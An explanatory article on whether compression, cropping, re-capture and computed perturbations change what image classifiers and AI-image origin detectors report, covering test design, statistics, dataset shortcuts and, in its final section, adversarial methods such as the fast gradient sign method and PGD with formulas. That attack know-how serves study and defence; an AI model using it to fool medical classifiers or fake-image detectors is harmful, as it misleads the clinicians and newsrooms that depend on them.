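# Do small changes to an image alter what an automated classifier reports?

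## What an image classifier reports and what counts as a small change

An image classifier is a program that takes a digital image and reports a category for it. Software for skin clinics may report "melanoma", a driver-assistance system "stop sign", and a tool for newsrooms "AI-generated". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which calculate a category using numbers fitted to labelled examples during training. The images they receive rarely come straight from a camera. Phones compress them, websites shrink them, and people crop them, write on them or photograph them off a screen. Some people also alter pixels deliberately to cause a wrong report. Any of these small changes can alter what a classifier reports. How often they do so depends on the kind of change, on whether the classifier categorizes images by content or by origin, and on how close the original image was to the boundary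 between categories.

### From pixels to a report

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, and each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, treat an image as an array of width × height × depth. Many classifiers first shrink or crop every picture to a fixed size, commonly 224 × 224 pixels, which gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. A 12-megapixel phone photograph loses more than 99 percent of its pixels in that step.

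The network passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and hands the results to the next layer. For a yes-or-no question the last layer produces a single number z, and a standard formula squeezes z into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A score of 0.97 means a probability of 97 percent only if about 97 in 100 images with that score belong to the category, which somebody has to check. The program reports the category if the score reaches a threshold, and not otherwise.

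Suppose a program scores two photographs of moles at 0.97 and 0.52 and reports "melanoma" for both because the scores are above its threshold of 0.5. Saving both files again with stronger compression lowers each score by 0.05, to 0.92 and 0.47. The report for the first photograph is still "melanoma", but the report for the second changes to "not melanoma". A change in the report between an image and its altered copy is called a flip. Both scores fell by the same amount but only one report flipped, so a flip is a poor measure of how far a change moved the score, and an unchanged report does not prove that the score stayed the same.

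The two photographs also differ in how far z must fall to lower their scores by 0.05. Lowering a score from 0.97 to 0.92 requires z to fall from 3.48 to 2.44, while lowering one from 0.52 to 0.47 requires a fall from 0.08 to −0.12, about a fifth as far. A borderline image is therefore more fragile, both because its score is closer to the threshold and because the same change in z moves that score further. Classifiers with many categories usually compute a score for each and report the category with the highest, so the gap between the two highest scores matters instead of the distance to a threshold.

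### Content and origin

A content classifier reports what an image shows, such as an object or a disease. An origin detector reports how the image was made, for instance with a camera or with a generative model, which is software that produces pictures from text prompts. A content classifier should report "dog" for both a photograph of a dog and a generated picture of one, while an origin detector should tell the two apart. A multimodal model, which is a language model that also accepts images and answers in words, can do either job, depending on the question.

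Content classifiers and origin detectors rely on different parts of the image. A picture of a dog still shows a dog after losing its finest detail, so the loss may hardly matter to a content classifier. But many origin detectors look for a generation trace, a statistical pattern that a generative model's software leaves in the pixels, and much of that pattern can be in the finest detail. Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues (2026) note in *VendorBench-100*, a comparison of 36 detectors, that small and heavily recompressed images have lost the evidence many detectors depend on.

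Some tools that report origin do not use such traces. *LAID* (2025) divides the field into passive methods, which analyse a finished image, and active methods, which look for a signal added when the image was generated. An origin detector in the strict sense is passive. It analyses the statistics of the pixels and needs no cooperation from whoever made the image. Active tools look for a watermark or metadata.

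A watermark reader searches an image's pixels for a hidden message. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), explains that an encoder inserts the message by altering the content slightly and a decoder extracts it later. Designers can make the mark robust, so that it withstands certain modifications, or fragile, so that even mild changes invalidate it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists one scheme, StegaStamp, as surviving printing and re-photographing, but adds that no watermark is secure against a determined attacker who fully knows the system. *LAID* cites a benchmark in which watermark readers generally outperform passive detectors, including on altered images. Watermark readers have this advantage only when the image's maker embedded a mark and the reader has access to the scheme.

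Metadata readers check the information stored with an image in its file, not the image itself. Older formats such as Exif, in which cameras record their settings, have no signature, and anyone can edit them. The newer standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, adds a cryptographic signature that becomes invalid if someone tampers with the record. Anyone can still delete the record, though, and *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that social media platforms routinely strip metadata on upload. A file can therefore lose its stated origin even when its pixels stay the same.

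*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), which is critical of the standard, distinguishes a file's history from the truth of its content. Young and colleagues, whose employer co-founded the coalition, agree that a valid provenance record does not prove the content true. Missing marks prove even less, because tagging generated content is a growing but still limited practice, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

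### Kinds of change

An adversarial perturbation is a small pixel change computed to make a classifier err, usually using the network's own arithmetic. It does not always succeed. Ordinary processing covers compression, resizing, cropping, blurring and similar steps that are not designed to mislead a classifier. How a change is chosen matters more than its size. Kurakin and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks misclassified images with computed perturbations far more often than images with much larger random noise.

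Added marks, such as captions, logos or stickers, alter a small area by a large amount, and anyone can see them. Re-capture means photographing or scanning an image that is printed, projected or shown on a screen, and it combines many alterations. In the experiment by Kurakin and colleagues, pixel values changed when an office printer scaled each page to the sheet, when a person photographed it by hand in ordinary indoor light, and when software cropped and straightened the picture.

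Edits made with generative tools need separate treatment because they can change the correct answer. Software that removes a passer-by from a beach photograph paints new pixels into the gap. A content classifier should still report "beach", but the image is now partly synthetic, so an origin detector may be right to change its report. Deshmukh and colleagues call such local edits the hardest family in their collection, since the genuine pixels around the edit dilute a score for the whole image. Other tools alter every pixel slightly through an autoencoder round trip, which compresses the image into a generator's internal code and decodes it again. Whether the result still counts as a photograph depends partly on the definition, which anyone testing a detector has to settle beforehand.

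### How large is a small change?

*Adversarial Examples* (2018) sets out the two measures that researchers mostly use. Here, x stands for the original values and x′ for the altered ones.

- Largest change: max |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|, the biggest difference in any single value. Its technical name is the L∞ distance.
- Root of the summed squares: √(Σ (x′ᵢ − xᵢ)²), the ordinary Euclidean distance, or L2.

The measures can rank the same changes differently. Adding 1 to every value in a 224 × 224 image gives a largest change of 1 and a Euclidean distance of √150,528, or about 388. Raising a single value from 0 to 255 gives 255 on both measures, so it is the bigger change by the first measure but the smaller one by Euclidean distance.

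Researchers who study adversarial perturbations usually set a budget, written epsilon, which is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. A budget of 8 on the 0 to 255 scale is often written as 8/255, or about 0.03, because many programs rescale pixel values to between 0 and 1. Kurakin and colleagues used budgets of 16 or less in most of their experiments, reasoning that people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all.

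Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) tested that kind of assumption in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*. They showed people photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat, let them strengthen a change step by step with an arrow key, and asked them to stop when they could just see a difference. After excluding inattentive participants, they had data from 42 people. In one comparison, they altered 288 red values in the cat photograph. The median participant noticed the change at 62 when those values were scattered over the picture and at 37 when they were around the eyes. Both versions altered the same number of values, so both measures, and every other measure in the same family, assign the same size to equal steps in either version, even though participants noticed a smaller change around the eyes because people look at eyes.

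For the panda image, participants noticed a change to the whole picture at a median of 9.5 steps but a change to a central square at 6, even though the square contained only about a ninth of the values. Sen and colleagues suspect that the edge of the square made the change easier to notice. The median of 9.5 also suggests that a budget of 16 does not guarantee that every pattern of change will be invisible. However, detection was easier in this test because participants could go back to the original at any time, whereas a person checking an upload normally has only the altered copy.

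Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel produces differences of up to 255 at every sharp black-and-white edge, so both measures give a very large value for a change that hardly anyone would see. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes this point about slight shifts and rotations, and adds that removing a few important edges can alter what people see even though the measured distance is small. A budget is a convenient limit for an experiment, but it cannot guarantee that a change is invisible, and it is of little use for describing a crop or a re-capture.

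### What JPEG compression does

JPEG, the format in which most digital cameras save photographs, saves space by discarding detail that people see poorly. The encoder separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at lower resolution, and divides the picture into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. It converts the 64 values in each block into the strengths of 64 wave patterns, or frequencies, which range from a flat tone to a fine chequerboard. It then divides each strength by a number from a table and rounds the result. If the divisor for a fine pattern is 50, a strength of 37 gives 0.74, which rounds to 1 and is decoded as 50, while a strength of 20 gives 0.4, which rounds to 0, and the pattern is lost. The tables normally contain larger divisors for finer patterns, so fine detail is lost first. The quality factor scales the divisors. The graphics library Skia applies a factor from 1 (low)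 to 100 (high) to standard tables, but other programs have their own scales. *Mapping JPEG compression levels between Adobe Photoshop and GIMP 2.4* (2007) matches Photoshop's setting of 12 to roughly 98 in GIMP, a free image editor, so a test report that gives "quality 80" should also name the software. Some rounding takes place even at 100, so saving a picture again can alter pixels that nobody edited.

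### Counting right and wrong reports

A classifier's recall is the share it flags of the images that should be flagged. Its false-positive rate is the share it flags of the images that should not be flagged. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, or (recall + 1 − false-positive rate) / 2. Deshmukh and colleagues, for example, chose 100 difficult images, 79 fake and 21 genuine, and used a threshold of 0.5 for every score. The counts for two commercial detectors, Reality Defender and TruthScan, are calculated from the published rates. The last row describes a hypothetical program that always answers "fake".

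| Detector | Fakes flagged (of 79) | Genuine flagged (of 21) | Recall | False-positive rate | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 66 | 2 | 84% | 10% | 85% | 87% | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 28 | 0 | 35% | 0% | 49% | 68% | 0.92 |
| Always "fake" | 79 | 21 | 100% | 100% | 79% | 50% | 0.50 |

The useless program scores well above TruthScan on plain accuracy because most of the images are fake, but it only matches a coin toss on balanced accuracy. The test has only 21 genuine photographs, so a single extra false alarm raises the false-positive rate by almost 5 percentage points. Small differences between detectors in this test therefore mean little.

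The last column, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine image, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. TruthScan has a higher AUROC than Reality Defender even though it misses 51 of the 79 fakes. Its scores rank the images well, but most of the fakes score below the 0.5 cut-off. The choice of cut-off may explain some of the misses, since the researchers used TruthScan's numerical score instead of the verdict it also returns. Claude Opus 4.8, a multimodal model in the same test, had the same recall and false-positive rate as TruthScan but an AUROC of only 0.79.

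AUROC can also miss changes in what a classifier reports. If compression lowers every score by 0.05, the order of the images and the AUROC stay the same, but the mole photograph that scored 0.52 is no longer reported as "melanoma". Detecting such changes requires counting the reports that differ at the threshold in use.

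## How to test whether a change alters the report

The most direct way to test whether a change alters a classifier's report is to compare its reports on each image and an altered copy of that image. Both versions have the same subject, camera and lighting, so these cannot explain a difference between the reports, as they could if a tester compared two separate collections of images. The test has seven steps.

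1. Fix the question. It should name the classifier, the exact change and the threshold, for example: "Does saving a genuine photograph at JPEG quality 75 in GIMP make this detector flag it at the current threshold?"
2. Collect images like those the classifier receives in use, and record the correct report for each.
3. Make an altered copy of every image.
4. Score the originals and the copies with the same program and settings.
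5. Count the flips in each direction.
6. Report each class separately, with an interval around each rate.
7. Repeat the test with one factor changed at a time, such as the compression quality.

The correct report is normally the same for the original and the changed image. An exception is a crop that cuts the mole out of a skin photograph. Pairs like this should be counted separately, because a different report may be correct.

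A result on one kind of image may not hold for another. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested their own origin detector, which combines five scores from three existing programs. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on 2,000 pictures of faces. On 80 screenshots, the interval around its AUROC included 0.5, so it may have done no better than guessing.

Software faults can also look like flips. Early versions of the system recorded a score of 0, which meant "confidently real", whenever a program failed to open an image. In a paired test, a damaged copy could therefore look like an image that the change had switched from "AI" to "real". A fault on one type of graphics chip caused the same document to score 1.00 on one run and 0.02 on another. Files with the same name in the "real" and "AI" folders also overwrote each other's results. A tester can guard against such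 errors by numbering the pairs, counting failures separately and scoring the untouched originals twice, since any flips between those two runs come from the software.

### A worked example

Suppose an origin detector scores 400 genuine photographs before and after a website recompresses them. It flags 12 of the originals and 31 of the copies.

| | Copy flagged | Copy not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
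| Original flagged | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Original not flagged | 24 | 364 | 388 |
| Total | 31 | 369 | 400 |

The false-positive rate rises from 3% to 7.75%, a net rise of 4.75 percentage points. But 24 photographs are newly flagged and 5 are cleared, so 29 reports flipped, or 7.25% of the total. The net figure is smaller because each cleared photograph cancels out a newly flagged one. If recompression had cleared all 12 photographs that were originally flagged and flagged 12 others, 24 reports would have flipped but the false-positive rate would have stayed at 3%.

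The difference between 24 and 5 could be chance. If recompression favoured neither direction, each flip would be like a coin toss, equally likely to add a flag or remove one. McNemar's test compares the two counts on that assumption and ignores the 371 pairs whose report stayed the same. With b newly flagged and c cleared photographs, its statistic is:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (24 − 5)² / (24 + 5) = 361 / 29 ≈ 12.4

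If the change had no real tendency to flip reports in one direction more than the other, a value of 3.84 or more would occur in about 5% of tests, and a value of 12.4 or more in about 0.04%. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the rise. But the statistic detects only an imbalance between the two directions, so it would be zero in the extreme case above, with 12 flips each way. For this reason, a test report should give both counts.

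The formula is an approximation, and when there are few flips, the conclusion can depend on which version of the test is used. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children examined before and after a stem cell transplant. A sign of lung complications appeared in 7 of them and disappeared in 1. The approximate formula gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least this lopsided by chance, of 0.034. The exact version, which adds up the coin-toss probabilities, gives 0.070, above the usual limit of 0.05. A compromise called mid-p, which counts the probability of the observed result at half weight, gives 0.039.

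Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each version would find a difference where none existed, in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs and a permitted error rate of 5%. The exact version's error rate never exceeded 3.7%, so it was stricter than necessary and missed real differences more often. The approximate formula's rate reached 5.4%, while mid-p's stayed just under 5%. They recommend mid-p, which a spreadsheet can calculate. For the 400 photographs, mid-p gives a p-value of 0.0003, so the choice of version doesn't change the conclusion. *TRIAGE*, a guide to evaluating medical AI, explains that McNemar's test can also compare two classifiers on the same images.

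### How precise the counts are

A small p-value does not show how large the effect is, which is why each rate needs an interval. For the net rise, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is:

√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n = √(29 − 361 / 400) / 400 ≈ 0.013

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval of 2.2 to 7.3 points. The flip rate of 7.25% has an interval of about 5.1% to 10.2%. The test shows that recompression leads to more false alarms, but the size of the increase is uncertain, since the upper end of its interval is about three times the lower end.

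A count of zero also needs an interval. Suppose a tester blurs 300 images slightly and finds no flips. If the true flip rate were p, the probability of seeing none in 300 independent pairs would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This is 5% when p is about 1%, so the test cannot rule out a rate of nearly 1 in 100. The interval's upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of pairs, so ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 pairs without a flip.

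These calculations assume that the pairs are independent. Ten crops of one photograph are not ten independent images, because whatever makes the first crop look suspicious is probably in the others too. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026), a study of origin detectors, used 4,491 genuine test images from only 499 photographs and calculated intervals with a paired bootstrap. In this method, a program draws photographs at random, with repeats allowed, until it has as many as the original collection, then recalculates the difference between two detectors. It does this 1,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Drawing whole photographs keeps all the versions of each one together.

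Reporting results separately for genuine and generated images reveals changes that overall accuracy can hide. Suppose the test above also includes 400 generated images, and recompression makes the detector flag 19 more of them. Overall accuracy stays the same, because these 19 additional correct reports offset the 19 additional false alarms on genuine photographs. Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026), in *REALIS*, a benchmark of 1.43 million images, compared clean and processed versions of the same images and found that detectors lost performance largely because they flagged more genuine ones.

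Testing many changes at once creates false discoveries. *REALIS* includes 35 kinds of change at five strengths, or 175 combinations. If none of them had any effect, about 9 would appear significant at the 5% level by chance. A tester can require a smaller p-value for each comparison, or first use Cochran's Q test to check whether any version differs. Cochran's Q test extends McNemar's test to three or more versions of each image. With either approach, the report should include the comparisons that showed no significant difference.

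### Why the threshold should come from genuine images

Many tests use a threshold of 0.5 because it is the default. Another common method is to try many thresholds on labelled images and keep the best. *Robustness of AI-Art Detectors under Generator Shift* (2026) selected the threshold with the highest balanced accuracy, which treats a missed fake and a false alarm as equally serious. The paper notes that this may not suit every use. A newsroom might accept more false alarms to miss fewer fakes, whereas a service that authenticates art may need very few false alarms.

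For an origin detector, this method has a further weakness, because the threshold depends on which generators produced the fakes in the collection. New generators keep appearing, and their images may score quite differently. The false-positive rate depends only on genuine images, which are easier to collect in advance. Pandey therefore set every threshold on genuine images alone, reasoning that an operator knows what real images look like but not which generator will come next. Pandey then measured recall for each generator at that threshold. Stating the false-positive rate also shows the trade-off between false positives and recall, although how likely a flagged image is to be fake also depends on how common fakes are.

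By contrast, a clinic using a content classifier to detect melanoma can reasonably choose a threshold from labelled examples of both classes, as long as it reports recall and the false-positive rate separately. This is reasonable because next year's melanomas will probably look much like this year's.

*Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) gives a rule for setting the threshold. Sort the scores of n genuine images from lowest to highest, choose a permitted false-positive rate ρ, and take the score in position j, where:

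j = (n + 1) × (1 − ρ), rounded up

With 5,000 images and a permitted rate of 5%, j is 5,001 × 0.95 = 4,750.95, which rounds up to 4,751. The detector flags only images that score above the 4,751st score in the list. If no scores are tied, 249 of the 5,000 images do. With fewer than 19 images, a rate of 5% would put j beyond the end of the list, so the rule would set an infinite threshold and the detector would flag nothing.

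In practice, 19 images are far too few. *IdeaLens* (2026), which describes a detector of AI-written text, sets a threshold only where the calibration set should produce at least 25 false positives. Applied to images, this standard requires 500 genuine photographs for a false positive rate of 5%, 2,500 for 1% and 25,000 for 0.1%. Even then, chance can easily produce 15 or 35 false positives instead of 25, so a threshold set on 500 photographs for a rate of 5% may have a true rate of anywhere from about 3% to 7%. The test should not include the photographs used to set the threshold.

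The rule also works only if future images resemble the calibration images. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) compared detectors on several collections of genuine images and found that the best threshold differed between collections for every detector except its own. *IdeaLens* therefore measures the actual false-positive rate on each new collection instead of assuming that the intended rate still holds.

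A change can also shift the scores of genuine images. Pandey set thresholds for a 5% false-positive rate on unprocessed photographs, then re-saved genuine photographs at JPEG quality 75. Pandey's own detectors, which look for traces of a generator's autoencoder, flagged 14.9% to 18.6% of the re-saved photographs. SimLBR, an existing detector trained on 162,000 generated images, flagged 3.7% to 5.7%. Setting a new threshold on re-saved photographs would bring the false alarms back to about 5%, but the test would then measure how well the detector can still separate genuine from generated images after compression. To count flips, a tester has to keep the original threshold, because a deployed detector does not adjust its threshold to each file's history.

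### Format and size shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is meant to detect. If the test images contain the same shortcut, the classifier can score very well by relying on it alone.

Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024) found in *Fake or JPEG?* that the genuine images in GenImage, a large and widely used collection, are JPEG files, while the generated ones are PNG files, which are compressed without loss. A detector trained on the collection can therefore learn to recognise JPEG compression and report its absence as "AI-generated". When the researchers saved the generated images as JPEG, the detectors missed many more of them, even at a quality setting of 95. This did not yet prove that the detectors relied on the file format, because compression might have destroyed the traces left by generation.

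The researchers then tested uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no traces of image generation for compression to destroy. One detector wrongly flagged about 20% of them as fake. After compression at quality 95 it flagged about 5%, and at quality 60 it flagged none. Compression alone made it report these photographs as genuine. Someone who tested only genuine photographs would have concluded that compression improves this detector, when it actually makes the detector miss fakes.

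The detectors also used image size as a shortcut. Each generator in GenImage produces images of a fixed size, from 128 × 128 to 1024 × 1024 pixels, while the photographs vary in size. The detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the fakes in their training set. Grommelt and colleagues retrained one type of detector on images with matching compression and similar sizes. Its average accuracy across all the generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though they had cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000.

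A test set can avoid the format shortcut in several ways. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) used a collection that stores both classes without JPEG compression, and a version of GenImage in which the fakes had a JPEG quality close to that of the photographs. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) saved every image through the same software with identical JPEG tables. With this method, a photograph that was already a JPEG is compressed twice and a former PNG only once, and Grommelt and colleagues warn that the second compression leaves its own marks. Starting from uncompressed images of both classes is therefore safer.

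Using a single file type is not enough either. The 2,000 faces in the test by Singh and colleagues were all JPEG files of 1024 × 1024 pixels, but the compression settings in the file headers were enough to separate the real faces from the generated ones. The researchers accept that this limits every result they report on that collection.

Pandey found an even simpler cue in Chameleon, a benchmark of web images intended as a hard test. All 14,863 real images are exactly 500 pixels wide, but only 1 of the 11,170 generated images is. Flagging every image of any other width would catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms. To look for such cues, Pandey trained simple classifiers on file properties alone. Width gave a perfect AUROC of 1, whereas file format and JPEG settings together gave 0.535, barely better than chance. Anyone can run this check before testing a detector.

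A detector does not necessarily use a shortcut that exists in the test set. Pandey gave each fake the dimensions of a randomly chosen real image and saved it again as a JPEG. SimLBR's recall, at a threshold set for 5% false positives, fell from 84.0% to 75.8%. But resizing and recompressing the fakes could have caused this loss alone. A control version therefore applied the same amount of resizing and the same compression but kept each fake's shape. That processing accounted for 5.8 points of the fall, leaving 2.4 points for the lost shortcut and the accompanying cropping. SimLBR shrinks every image to a fixed square before analysing it, so it had little access to the original width.

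Removing a size difference can determine the result. In another experiment, Pandey used images from nine generators, each paired with the camera photograph that its prompt described. The photographs were more than 4,000 pixels wide, much larger than the fakes. Pandey shrank each photograph to the size of its fake in one version and cropped a piece of that size from the middle in the other. Both versions used the same fakes and detectors.

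When the photographs were shrunk, the best of Pandey's detectors had a recall 4.4 points higher than SimLBR's (95% interval 1.9 to 7.1). When they were cropped, its recall was 9.7 points lower (6.1 to 13.2). Both intervals exclude zero, so either experiment alone would have looked conclusive. The intervals account for the random choice of test images, but not for the choice of how to prepare them. Neither preparation is neutral, because shrinking averages neighbouring pixels and may leave traces of its own, while cropping keeps the camera's pixels but shows only a small part of the scene. Pandey recommends reporting more than one form of matching.

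### Changing one factor at a time

A realistic test may combine several changes. For *REALIS*, Gushchin and colleagues applied between one and five kinds of processing to each image in random order. Many pictures online have been through something similar, but if the classifier's report changes after an image is resized, blurred and compressed, a tester can't tell which step caused it. Gushchin and colleagues recorded the order and strength of the steps for every image so that others could analyse them separately. A tester with fewer images can learn more by making one copy at each of several compression qualities and keeping everything else fixed.

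The classifier's settings are factors too. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (Zhou and Wang, 2026) examined detectors that use existing networks without any training on real and fake examples. One detector encodes and decodes an image with an autoencoder, then uses a second network, the backbone, to measure how much the result differs from the original, on the assumption that generated images change less. Zhou and Wang tried two backbones (AlexNet and VGG-16) and two ways of preparing images (resizing the shorter side to 512 pixels before cropping, and cropping at the original resolution). The test set had 800 real and 700 fake images. The table gives the AUROC before and after JPEG compression.

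| Backbone | Preparation | No added compression | Quality 70 | Quality 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Resized | 0.740 | 0.757 | 0.762 |
| VGG-16 | Resized | 0.825 | 0.794 | 0.776 |
| AlexNet | Original resolution | 0.735 | 0.708 | 0.693 |
| VGG-16 | Original resolution | 0.785 | 0.725 | 0.694 |

Compression appears to improve detection in the first row and harm it in the other three. Changing either the backbone or the preparation reverses the trend, so a study that tried only the first combination could have reported that its detector improves under compression.

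Part of the apparent benefit came from the test set. The images were from GenImage, where the genuine ones had already been through JPEG compression, so another round degraded them less than the generated ones. When Zhou and Wang saved every image as a JPEG at quality 95 before the test, the rise in the first row shrank from 0.022 to 0.011. Almost all of the remaining rise came from one generator, BigGAN, whose small images became easier to detect after compression. The extra step changed the AUROC before further compression by no more than 0.01 for any detector, so a format shortcut can distort a test of robustness while barely changing the main result.

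Preparation also changed which generators' images seemed easy to detect. With VGG-16, the AUROC for BigGAN was 0.911 with resizing but 0.528, close to chance, at the original resolution. For Midjourney, resizing lowered the AUROC from 0.989 to 0.834. Each figure is based on only 100 fakes, but differences this large are unlikely to be due to chance alone. Zhou and Wang did not set thresholds, so their results do not show how many reports would flip.

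## Pixel changes computed to cause an error

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered that adversarial perturbations can mislead deep image classifiers while remaining almost invisible.

They took a correctly classified picture x and a wrong category l, and looked for the smallest change r that would make the network report l. An exact answer is too hard to calculate, so their program minimised this sum instead:

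c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is high when the network gives category l a low probability. The first term penalises large changes, the second penalises changes that fail to produce the wrong report, and the constant c sets the balance between them. The search succeeded for every picture tested. AlexNet, a network that names the subject of a photograph, reported "ostrich" for a series of altered pictures of other things. Over 64 examples, the average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

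Random noise was much less effective at causing errors than computed changes. On small pictures of handwritten digits, computed changes with a typical size of about 0.06 made a network misclassify every digit. Random noise about 16 times larger left the digits hardly legible to people, yet the network still classified about half of them correctly.

### Using the gradient

During training, software calculates how much the loss would change if each weight in the network were increased slightly on its own, then adjusts the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. These rates of change, or slopes, together form the gradient. The software can also calculate slopes for an image's pixels by keeping the weights fixed. An image of 224 × 224 pixels, with three color values per pixel, has 150,528 slopes, and the software can calculate all of them using backpropagation, in a single pass from the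 last layer back to the first.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into a one-step formula, the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y))

Here, x is the image, y its correct category, θ the network's weights, L the loss for the correct category and ε the budget. ∇ₓ gives the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel value, and "sign" keeps only whether that slope is positive or negative. Suppose three pixel values are 100, 150 and 200, with slopes of 0.3, −0.02 and 0.001 per grey level. With a budget of 2, they become 102, 148 and 202, and the loss rises by about 2 × (0.3 + 0.02 + 0.001) = 0.64. Changing the third value adds only about 0.002 to the loss, but it doesn't reduce how far the other two can move, because the budget limits each value separately.

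Goodfellow and colleagues used this formula to change what GoogLeNet, another photograph classifier, reported. They altered each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. They also tested digit classifiers with a budget of 0.25, or about 64 grey levels. That change is easy to see, but the digits remain legible. One network misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. A high confidence score therefore does not show that an image is unaltered.

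The one-step formula uses slopes measured at the original image, and these can change along the way. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used a version that takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes at each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α × sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xₜ, y))]

The step size is α, and Π is a projection that moves any value outside the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8 and steps of 2, a value that starts at 100 might move to 102, 104, 106 and 108. A fifth step in the same direction would take it to 110, so the projection moves it back to 108. If its slope changes sign, the value moves down again. This procedure is called projected gradient descent, or PGD.

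PGD can find a change that raises the classifier's loss but miss the one that raises it most. To see how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were all close together. More restarts would therefore probably not have found a much worse change, although one could still exist that PGD does not reach by following the slope of the loss.

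### Why tiny changes add up

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get z, the number that determines the score. Suppose it has 150,528 inputs on a scale from 0 to 1, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. The slope of z for each input is simply its weight. To lower z, a program reduces the inputs with positive weights and raises those with negative ones. If each input changes by one grey level, or 1/255, the total shift is:

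150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

If the direction of each change is random instead, about half of the changes raise z and half lower it, so they mostly cancel out. The typical size of what remains grows only with the square root of the number of inputs:

√150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 0.015

The aligned changes shift z 388 times as far as random noise does, though both change every pixel value by the same amount. A fall of 5.9 in z would take the mole photograph that scored 0.97 down to 0.08, while a shift of 0.015 would leave its score at 0.97 after rounding. To match the aligned changes, random noise would have to alter each value by 388 grey levels, which is more than the whole scale. Noise as small as the aligned changes is therefore usually harmless, although it can still change the result for an image almost exactly at the threshold.

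Goodfellow and colleagues showed the effect in a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after the one-step change with a budget of 0.25. They also tried to protect a deeper network by adding random noise to its training images, but the network still misread 86% to 90% of digits altered with the one-step formula, about the same as without the noise. Random noise almost never points in the harmful direction, so the network had few harmful changes to learn from.

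### The dispute over causes

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that deep networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers. When the team gradually enlarged a perturbation, the values used to compute the scores changed along nearly straight lines, and the wrong report stayed the same over a wide range of perturbation sizes. This was evidence against what many researchers had suspected, that deep networks are so irregular that correct and incorrect reports lie side by side. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make training easier, so on this view the vulnerability is a by-product of a useful choice.

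A network that replaces negative sums with zero is exactly linear as long as the same sums stay negative, so its possible inputs divide into regions, each with its own linear formula. If the linear explanation were strictly true, an image and its perturbed copy would be in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that they are in different regions, and that the network is less linear in the direction of the perturbation than in a random direction.

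This rules out the strict version, but small contributions can still add up when the slopes vary along the way. The number of inputs cannot be the whole cause either, because ordinary evidence, such as the shape of a mole, is spread over many pixels and adds up in the same way. It is still unclear why training gives so much weight to small changes that people ignore.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that these changes carry real information about the category. They define a feature as any number f(x) calculated from an image x, scaled so that its average over all images is zero. With two categories labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, meaning that f(x) tends to have the same sign as the label. A useful feature is robust if this average stays positive even after the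 worst permitted change to every image, and non-robust if it does not. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier learns both kinds.

They tested the idea by training a network on pictures that seem to have the wrong labels:

1. Take a photograph, for example of a dog, and choose another category, such as "cat".
2. Compute a small perturbation that makes an existing network report "cat".
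3. Label the altered photograph "cat", although it still looks like a dog.
4. Do this for the whole training set, train a new network on the result, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

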